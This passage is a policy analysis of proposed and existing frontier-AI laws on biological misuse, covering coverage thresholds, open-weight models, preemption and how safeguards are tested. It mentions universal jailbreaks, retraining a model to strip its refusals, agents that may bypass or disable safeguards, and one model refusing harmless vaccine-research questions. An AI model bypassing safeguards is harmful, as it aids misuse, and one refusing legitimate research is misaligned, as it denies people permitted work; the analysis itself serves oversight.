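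The maximum fine, charged for every day, would total about 1.2% of turnover, slightly more than the company saved. It would remove the financial reason to drop the safeguard only if the company expected at least an 82% chance of paying it in full. This is a much stronger deterrent than a single $1 million fine, but it still depends on somebody quickly noticing that the safeguard is gone and a court imposing a severe penalty. Yearly audits would help detect this.

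The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Penalties for violating an order could reach $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

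The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model already giving people otherwise unavailable help with a pathogen qualifies, even if nobody knows of a planned attack. A developer would probably reply that "imminent" must mean more than this. The developer could ask for a hearing and later challenge a final order in court.

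Emergency orders would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would protect companies from improvised orders but leave the government with no lawful alternative if the procedure proved too slow.

### Why some developers want a federal law

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessors on 15 September 2026, six days after calling for mandatory national rules, as Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026) reported. OpenAI already pays outside firms to attack its safeguards, so the requirement would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that does little outside testing. Its support for this provision does not necessarily mean that it endorses the whole bill.

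OpenAI supported three biological-data bills as well, and said they would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. What is known of these bills fits that description poorly:

- The Web of Biological Data Act would tell the Energy Department to build a single entry point where US researchers could find good biological data. A national laboratory would run a pilot within a year and a full system within five.
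- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST help develop standards that make biological data usable in AI models, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*. Some federally funded research would have to meet minimum requirements, so part of the bill is a funding condition.
- The third is the Scale Biology Act, which Reuters names without describing.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, recommended the ideas behind the first two. Its announcement, *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), presents them mainly as a way to speed up research and compete with China, and mentions no duty on AI developers. Better data would help people who train biological AI models, including the kinds that can be misused. Refusal training doesn't work on these models, but the proposed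 entry point could reduce misuse if it limited who could download the most hazardous data. The announcement promises security against Chinese exploitation and privacy breaches, but not against someone designing a pathogen.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter law in the November essay that announced the company's delays. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The FRONTIER Act covers the assessments and outside testing for the largest developers, and its emergency orders could stop training in extreme cases, but it has no waiting period.

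Amodei's position follows from Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. If competition prevents a company from keeping a safeguard that its competitors lack, a law that binds all of them removes the problem, at least among American companies. This is the best argument for a national mandate, although a company that had already paid for expensive safeguards would be expected to want one anyway.

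Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by burdening smaller competitors. Leading developers do stand to gain from rules that resemble what they already do, but the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on those same companies. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill targets a "handful of companies" and not startups.

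Sacks's charge fits the middle group in the table better. A challenger that had spent $1 billion and earned little would need a framework, an auditor and regular risk summaries, which would take a larger share of its money than of OpenAI's. Even so, an audit would probably cost little compared with $1 billion of development. Capture is a more serious worry when the Under Secretary writes the detailed rules, because the companies have most of the expertise.

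### What preemption would add and remove

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to replace what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Developers must already follow California's SB 53 and, from January, New York's RAISE Act, which have different deadlines and require reports to different offices. A single federal report would save work and would go to a government with intelligence agencies and its own model testers, which no state can match. The federal bill is also stricter in some respects, particularly on audits, stolen weights and daily fines.

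The patchwork is still fairly small, however. Few states have passed such laws, and New York took its main definitions from California, so a company that complies with one state's law has done much of the work of complying with the other's.

Preemption could also remove duties before anything replaced them. The bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reports, outside audits or approval, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. It gives no separate starting date for this ban, which would therefore presumably apply at once, while the federal duty to publish a framework would begin up to a year later. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, large developers might have no enforceable duty to publish a framework until July 2028. In that case, the government could take until late December 2027 to open the channel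 for incident reports.

Whether SB 53 would survive depends largely on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. California could argue that SB 53 is an old obligation. A developer could answer that the bill bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that a uniform standard makes little sense if California keeps its own. A court would have to decide, perhaps before the federal duties start.

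Some of the losses would be permanent. The bill would stop states from requiring reports on the "material failure of a safety mitigation", such as a broken biological classifier, but its own list of reportable incidents omits such failures. California bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The federal bill would penalise a developer's false statements only in the report that accompanies a model, the developer's registration, and a very large developer's report to the government on how it is responding to its verifier.

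State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause a state's lawsuit. The June draft had a similar rule, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as letting the federal government "immediately freeze and override" a state's case. Under the July bill, the state's case could resume if a court dismissed the federal one without deciding the matter. An administration that opposed regulation could still delay a state for a long time by suing and then doing little to advance the case.

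The July bill meets some of the consumer advocates' objections. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws, including the unfair-competition law that California is using against OpenAI. The bill would not preempt California's new duties on DNA suppliers because those companies are not AI developers.

States might keep the power to set a direct safeguard standard, because a law that only required developers to block dangerous biological requests would not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reports. If courts read the bill this way, it would displace the existing mild state laws but allow stricter ones, which no state has yet passed. The sponsors probably don't intend this, and developers would contest it.

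Congress could keep a single national rule and avoid most of these losses. It could let each state duty stand until the matching federal duty takes effect, and preserve any state duty with no federal counterpart. It could also restore the June draft's three-year limit on the ban on state rules. Companies would then be less certain about the long term, but legislators would have to check whether the federal rules had worked before extending the ban.

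## Which AI providers a mandate would reach

Current laws on AI safeguards mostly define the providers they cover by size, measured by how much computing power went into a model and how much money its developer makes or spends. This is a workable way to identify OpenAI or Anthropic, but it works less well for a small company with cheaper methods, a university that models DNA, or someone who downloads a finished model and changes it.

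The six providers in this table are invented, as are their figures. The last column gives annual revenue unless it says otherwise.

| Provider | What it does | Operations used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Sells closed general-purpose models from the United States | 5 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion; $40 billion spent on AI in three years |
| Small firm | Sells one closed general-purpose US model, nearly as capable but trained more cheaply | 6 × 10²⁵ | $20 million; $300 million spent on AI in three years |
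| Chinese developer | Gives away an open-weight general-purpose model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion including affiliates; $3 billion spent on AI in three years |
| University | Publishes a biological AI model that designs DNA sequences | 2 × 10²⁴ | Research grants |
| Modifier | Retrains the Chinese model so that it stops refusing its customers' questions | 10²² of its own | $5 million |
| Cloud host | Rents out computers and runs the Chinese model for paying users | None | $50 billion |

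### The tests and their figures

The thresholds below come from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the U.S. House bill.

| Law | Models covered | Developers with heavier duties | Who can move the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
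| SB 53 | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | The legislature |
| RAISE Act | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | The same | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, normally above 10²³ operations and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Those with a model above 10²⁵ operations, or one that the Commission designates | The Commission, for the 10²⁵ line |
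| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI; heaviest duties above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An Under Secretary, upwards only |

Training computation is popular with legislators because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But outsiders find computation hard to check. A count by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, included only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (two from xAI and one from OpenAI) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count is probably incomplete because it relies on estimates.

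Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed computation threshold misses more of them over time. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. New York removed this provision, and CSIS suggests that legislators saw that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover developers that spend over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. The figures seem chosen to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million.

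In Europe, the complaint is that the 10²⁵ threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but it can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the threshold implies.

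Revenue shows who can afford to comply, but not how dangerous a model is. Under SB 53, a developer that passes 10²⁶ operations with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report on its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in SB 53 and New York's Act apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions from investors and few sales could neglect these duties without risking those fines. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers of any size. Its spending test is also better at identifying rich start-ups, but a company must meet the revenue test as well, so one that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest group.

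Only the EU AI Act sets a figure for the number of users. Its Annex XIII lists user numbers among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Counting users makes some sense because a service with 100 million users is more likely to have an attacker among them than one with a thousand. But one user is enough for an attack, and nobody can count the users of a downloaded model.

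Measured capability is the most direct indicator of a model's danger. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. A draft of SB 53 had a weaker provision, which the final law left out. It required the Attorney General to report to legislators if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators would have had to pass another law to cover those developers. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill, in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

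Using a capability test to determine who is bound also has a weakness, because someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies. A company that wants to avoid coverage has a reason to test badly or not at all. It seems better to base the testing requirement on the amount of computation and the safeguard requirement on the test results.

### Who is bound in the example

| Provider | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (if passed) |
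|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Safety framework, risk reports, incident reports | The same, plus registration | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Framework, yearly audit, licensed verifier, incident reports |
| Small firm | Nothing | Nothing | As for the large developer, if it offers the model in the EU | Nothing |
| Chinese developer | As for the large developer, on paper | As for the large developer, if the model runs in New York | As for the large developer, if the model is available in the EU | Framework, yearly audit, incident reports |
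| University | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Modifier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing as a model provider | Unclear |
| Cloud host | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing as a model provider | Nothing, except perhaps under an emergency order |

None of the three American texts covers the small firm, although its model is nearly as capable as the large developer's. If its next model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the firm would have to publish basic reports and report incidents under all three, but it still wouldn't need a safety framework under any of them.

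Whether a mandate covers the modifier depends on whose computation counts. Under all three American texts, a model's total includes the computation used for both the original training run and later changes. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a developer only if it used, or intends to use, the qualifying amount of computation itself, and the modifier used a tiny fraction of that. The FRONTIER Act leaves out this condition, so the government could argue that the modifier has "trained" a frontier model because the original run counts towards the total.

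The Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵, some 6,700 times the computation of a modifier that used 10²² operations. The rule exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes from being treated as new providers. But it also misses the modifications that matter most for misuse, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than building its knowledge of biology.

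### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of its safeguards stop working, because users can run the model on computers the developer doesn't control. Classifiers, account monitoring and user vetting depend on requests passing through the developer's service. Refusal training is built into the weights, but users can train it away. The developer also cannot correct mistakes in copies that people already have.

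Leaving hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, since a user cannot simply recover knowledge that the model never acquired. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may restore part of what filtering removed. Releasing a model's weights does not affect DNA order screening, which is one reason AI developers want suppliers to screen orders.

A law on open-weight models therefore has to act mainly before release. It could require a developer to:

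- test the model with its refusals removed and after further training on biological data, since an attacker could have that version;
- exclude specified hazardous data from training and keep records that an inspector could check;
- offer the model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights, and watch for misuse;
- withhold the weights if the model crosses a biological threshold and the remaining safeguards are too weak.

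The data requirement has to apply before training, when developers filter their data. A developer that discovers a problem in later capability tests may have to retrain the model from the beginning, at great expense. A computation threshold is useful because it can trigger the duty while the developer is still choosing its data. The requirement would also burden vaccine researchers, who would lose a free model with detailed knowledge of pathogens. A developer could reduce this loss by offering them a separate model through trusted access.

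Current law doesn't specifically require any of the four steps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat publishing weights as a form of deployment, so a covered developer must publish a report when it releases them. The FRONTIER Act goes a little further and names the release of weights as a change that can call for a new risk assessment. The EU's rules are the most demanding. They normally exempt open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if a model poses systemic risk. Those developers must then test the model and reduce its risks, like other developers of such models. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

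#### Would a mandate drive users to unregulated models?

Opponents of a national mandate argue that strict domestic rules would push people towards foreign or downloadable models with no safeguards. Both honest users and attackers might switch if filters block their work. Only the attackers' switching would directly increase the risk of misuse, though losing honest customers would weaken the companies that comply.

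A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *b* be the share of attackers' requests that regulated models block, *d* the share of attackers who switch to an unregulated model, and *u* how useful that model is compared with a regulated one whose safeguards are off. The help that attackers get, as a share of what they would get with no safeguards anywhere, is

$$H = (1-d)(1-b) + d \times u$$

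Suppose that voluntary safeguards block half of the requests and nobody switches, so *H* is 0.50. A mandate raises the share of requests blocked, *b*, to 0.9 but drives 30% of attackers to an unregulated model that is 80% as useful. *H* is then 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31, so the mandate helps. It would increase *H* only if more than about 57% of attackers switched. If the unregulated model were only 40% as useful, the mandate would help even if all of them switched.

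The argument is strongest when free models are nearly as good as regulated ones, as these invented numbers illustrate. It also applies more to skilled attackers, who can run a model themselves, than to novices who would use whatever chatbot they already have.

#### The reply from market access

A government can answer part of this argument by regulating everyone who sells in its market. Article 2 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026) covers any provider, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission counts downloads and cloud access, as well as sales, as placing a model on the market. The Chinese developer would therefore have the same duties in Europe as its American competitors. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers companies in "interstate or foreign commerce".

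Penalties can work on companies that have European business to lose. If a Chinese developer's parent group sells other services in Europe, a fine or a ban could persuade the developer to filter its training data. A developer with no European business could ignore an order to do so, and a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no local assets.

Market rules become much weaker once people have downloaded the weights. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw its model, but existing copies would keep working on people's own machines. With a closed model, a government can control access even after release. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

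The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same problem. An order would cover modified copies of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. An unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone would probably not be bound.

Cloud hosts may offer a better point of control. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who use open-weight models rent it or pay a host to run the model for them. A host could restore some of the safeguards lost on release by filtering requests and checking customers. SB 1047 would have made operators of computing clusters check their customers' identities, but CSIS found no similar duty on computing providers in the newer state laws, and EU legislators never considered one. A duty on hosts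 would miss hosts in other countries and small models that run on a personal computer. It would still reach the cloud host in the example, which is rich, easy to find and able to see who its customers are, but currently has almost no obligations.

### Biological AI models and the agents that run them

The university's model falls outside the American texts for two separate reasons. It used a fiftieth of the computation they require, and it isn't a general-purpose model, which all three define as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. Lowering the computation threshold alone would therefore not bring the model under them. New York also exempts academic research on AI by its accredited colleges and universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption.

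The model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²³ operations, but it generates DNA sequences instead of the language or pictures that the Commission's usual test requires. The Commission can make an exception if a model is general enough, which a specialised DNA model probably isn't. Even a model that generates text can fall outside the rules if its developer trained it for a narrow task, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

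The type of training data would be a better test. President Biden's rescinded executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The university's model would have exceeded it. But this test would also cover harmless models, such as one trained on crop genomes, and miss dangerous ones that are small or trained on a few carefully chosen datasets.

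Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend federal rules with thresholds for both computation and biological capability, applied to AI models and automated laboratories "independently or when combined". Requirements would depend on the risk, such as biological design or DNA synthesis. They also want a federal office to oversee biological data, with tighter access to the most sensitive datasets and more openness from AI developers about their training data. Controlling a few hazardous datasets could be easier than regulating every laboratory that might use them, though it would not affect data that is already public.

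The report also proposes making biosafety and biosecurity compliance a condition of federal research funding. Like other funding conditions, this would apply to a university that receives federal research money but not to a privately funded company with the same model.

#### What agents change

AI agents can increasingly do the skilled work of running a biological model, such as preparing its input and interpreting its output. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already carry out initial steps in selecting and operating several biological tools. The Forum adds that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. If so, a university would gain less protection from vetting its users.

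Another RAND study that the Frontier Model Forum cites, from July 2026, suggests that safeguards inside the biological model are also unlikely to be enough by themselves, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum wants coordinated safeguards across the agent, the biological tool and the computers they run on. It also recommends monitoring designed for agents, since the warning signs may be spread across many software commands rather than appear in one suspicious question.

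Regulators can already address part of this risk under SB 53, which excludes harm from a frontier model used with other software only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". If the large developer's agent ran the university's model and contributed materially to an attack, the large developer would seem to have been responsible for assessing that danger. A company that tested its agent without biological tools could therefore underestimate a risk that the law covers. The Forum recommends evaluating agents and biological tools together, although its members would benefit if toolmakers and governments took on part of the work.

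The gap is wider with open-weight models. Suppose an attacker runs the modifier's version of the Chinese model on the cloud host's computers and uses it to operate the university's model. The modifier, the host and the university have no clear duty to prevent this under any of the four texts. The Chinese developer has duties on paper, but it cannot see the attacker or stop the model.

### Uniform duties or scaled ones

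The main argument for lighter duties on small developers is cost. If a full set of frameworks, audits and reports cost $2 million a year, it would take less than 0.01% of the large developer's revenue and 10% of the small firm's. Uniform rules could therefore leave the market to today's biggest companies. The FRONTIER Act's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, defends the bill's focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

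That phrase treats the largest developers and the most advanced models as a single group. The difference matters in biology because a pathogen is just as dangerous if a small company's model helped to make it. An exemption also gives attackers an alternative. The switching calculation applies to an exempt firm in California as much as to a foreign one, and a novice would find the Californian firm's chatbot easier to use than downloaded weights.

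A mandate could instead set stricter duties for more capable models and base help with compliance on the developer's size. Every developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than, say, 10²⁵ operations would run a short standard biological test, as would developers of biological models trained on specified hazardous data. If the test cost $100,000, the small firm would spend 0.5% of its revenue on it. Only developers whose models did worryingly well would need strong safeguards, and a government laboratory could run further tests for those that could not afford them. This approach would cost more to administer than a revenue threshold, and it would rely on tests that have repeatedly become too easy for newer models. But the small firm and the large developer would have the same safeguard duty if their models were equally dangerous.

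California is not yet moving to cover smaller developers. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. But it asked for definitions that track "well-resourced" developers and models at the frontier, so the department is unlikely to recommend covering small firms or universities.

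## Testing whether safeguards work

The FRONTIER Act would have licensed verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anyone applying such a rule needs two measurements: how much the model could help an attacker with its safeguards off, and how much of that help the safeguards stop. If *U* is the help available without safeguards and *s* is the share that the safeguards stop, the help that remains is

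$$R = U \times (1 - s)$$

If one hypothetical model offers an attacker 10 units of help and its safeguards stop 90% of it, while another offers 2 units and its safeguards stop half, both leave the attacker with 1 unit. Nobody can yet measure in such units how much help a model offers or how much its safeguards stop, but the calculation shows why a refusal rate means little without knowing how capable the model is.

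Even together, the two measurements do not estimate risk. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which sets out the plans of an international group of testers, makes this point about every kind of test in use. To estimate risk from a score, someone has to specify who the attacker is and what they are trying to do, then show that the model removes an obstacle in their way. For example, a model's knowledge of virology adds little danger if the attacker cannot get a laboratory.

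### Measuring what a model could do

Question sets are the easiest test to run. They are quick to repeat, and anyone with the questions can use them on several models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI examined company reports from mid-2025 and found that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

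Testers usually compare a model's score with that of human experts, but the experts' score depends on the test conditions. For several tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. They would probably have scored higher with a day per question and a colleague to consult.

Epoch AI argues that a model that does badly on these questions probably adds little risk, but that a high score doesn't show a model is dangerous, because the questions leave out much of real laboratory work. NTI adds that a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

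Controlled uplift studies come closer to the real concern because they measure what people achieve. The largest in a physical laboratory is the trial with 153 novices mentioned at the start. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked unguided on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

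With so few successes, the comparison is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

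On one of the tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked hands-on skill. In a reanalysis this November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%. Some failures attributed to poor hands-on skill may instead have resulted from bad advice from the models, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

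The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and never asked participants to combine the steps. But participants had only eight weeks and less reason to persevere than an attacker would have. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. The 57 participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* were about four times as accurate with AI as without it, and the 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 rules out a small effect. With AI, they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting the best performance from them. The study is limited because only ten people took the written tests and everyone knew whether they had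 AI.

These results mainly concern the planning phase of an attack, as does a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. A regulator who relied only on the planning studies would probably overestimate what novices can do, but relying only on the laboratory trial might lead them to underestimate what current models offer.

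### Measuring what the safeguards stop

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to ask a model both dangerous and harmless questions and count how many it refuses. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put the same 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers. Biologists wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

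The harmless questions matter because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. Most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused dangerous questions most often, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused were the kind a vaccine researcher might ask, about subjects close to dangerous ones.

BioTIER uses direct questions, without trying to trick the model into answering. It also counts any substantive answer to a dangerous question as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. A model that gives useless answers can therefore look as unsafe as one that gives useful ones.

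Testers attack safeguards to see whether they withstand more determined users. AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But its experts took 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

A rule could require a safeguard to withstand a certain amount of expert effort, and regulators could raise that amount over time. If every safeguard eventually fails, a rule that required an unbreakable one would ban every model. Expert effort is an incomplete measure, though, because once an expert shares a jailbreak, other people can use it in minutes. A company also has to notice the jailbreak and fix it quickly.

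### GovAI's proposed common standard

In June 2026 GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed a way to make such tests more useful. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared question sets, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and the share of harmless requests they block.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and what the model does when they succeed.
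3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, because access tiers and platforms may have different protections.
4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model's biological uplift grows, even between two capability thresholds.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
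7. Add other oversight if those researchers get a model with looser restrictions.

Strengthening safeguards between thresholds would probably change company practice the most. Company policies have only one or two biological thresholds, so they may require the same safeguards for a model that barely crosses a threshold as for one far beyond it. Separate reports on each way a company offers a model would fill another gap, since a company can test its own chatbot thoroughly but say little about the version that other businesses build on.

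GovAI acknowledges that today's tests mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. A set of 542 questions cannot show whether a company would notice one customer's suspicious behaviour over three months. GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine results from all the safeguards and indicate which kinds of attacker the safeguards are adequate against. These levels are the closest thing yet to a general pass mark, but they are only a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much good monitoring can make up for weak refusals.

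### Why companies' results are hard to compare

A model's score depends on its setup, including its tools, its safeguards and how long it may reason before answering. NTI notes that changing the reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change the score, and that reports don't always give the setting. Evaluators also use different scoring rules. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio differed in how they treated questions that GPT-6 Astra refused to answer.

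Companies also use private tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its newest model to predict 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. This is a better test because the model cannot have seen the answers in training. But outsiders cannot run it on a competitor's model. In 2025 Epoch AI found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's tests, except for public question sets that had become too easy.

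Better reporting would solve part of the problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compared three company reports with STREAM, a standard that lists what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological question set. The EU's rules require companies to report their evaluations but largely let them choose the format. But even complete reports would not make two different tests measure the same ability. The most reliable solution is for one tester to run the same test on every model in the same way.

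BioTIER can be used to test refusals, and at least one developer has used it to compare models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's own model a score of 64.6% on the dangerous questions, second among 13 models. A developer that runs its own comparison chooses which competitors to include, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat it.

### Why safeguards need retesting

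Suppose a new model offers 20 units of help instead of the previous model's 10, and its safeguards still stop 90%. The help that gets through doubles from 1 unit to 2. To bring it back to 1, the safeguards would have to stop 95%, halving the share that gets through. A company's models may therefore be getting less safe even if it reports the same refusal rate for each one.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July:

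| Model | Dangerous questions refused, May | Dangerous questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

A certificate issued in May would have been badly out of date by July for three of the four. Gemini's improvement came with a new filter outside the model.

Progress elsewhere can weaken a safeguard even if the safeguard itself doesn't change. For example, restricting access to a biological model offers less protection if AI agents can rebuild the model from public information, an ability AISI measured in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Leaving hazardous data out of training worked well in the open protein models AISI tested for *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), but the protection may not last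 if users train the model further.

A law could therefore require new tests at each release, after any major change to the safeguards, and at fixed intervals. Question sets and jailbreak tests are fast enough for this, but laboratory trials are not. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. By then, companies had released better models. Epoch AI suggests running such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release.

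### Who should do the testing

A developer, a paid outside firm and a government institute each have different strengths.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Expertise | Sensitive findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including versions without safeguards and records of real use | Weak, because a bad result can delay its own product | Knows the model best; its knowledge of biology varies | Keeps them private and chooses what to publish |
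| Paid outside firm | Whatever the developer agrees to, often for only a few days | Partial, because the developer is its customer | Often specialises in biology | Can hide test answers from the developer, but may need its consent to publish |
| Government institute | By agreement, unless a law lets it demand access | No product to sell, but politicians may put pressure on it | May know more about real threats; has to compete with companies for staff | Can handle classified material, though the public may learn little |

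Developers have to do much of the testing because they need the results while they are building the model. But Epoch AI points out that they also have a reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions. An outside firm can guard against some of this. SecureBio keeps the answers to its private tests from the companies it works with, and gives them only overall scores so that they cannot train a model for particular tasks. It also forbids them from training on any part of the tests.

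Outside work is not always free of industry influence. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the trial's design. Having experts check a paper for dangerous details is sensible, but it would be better if the industry had no seat on the board that decides whether to publish.

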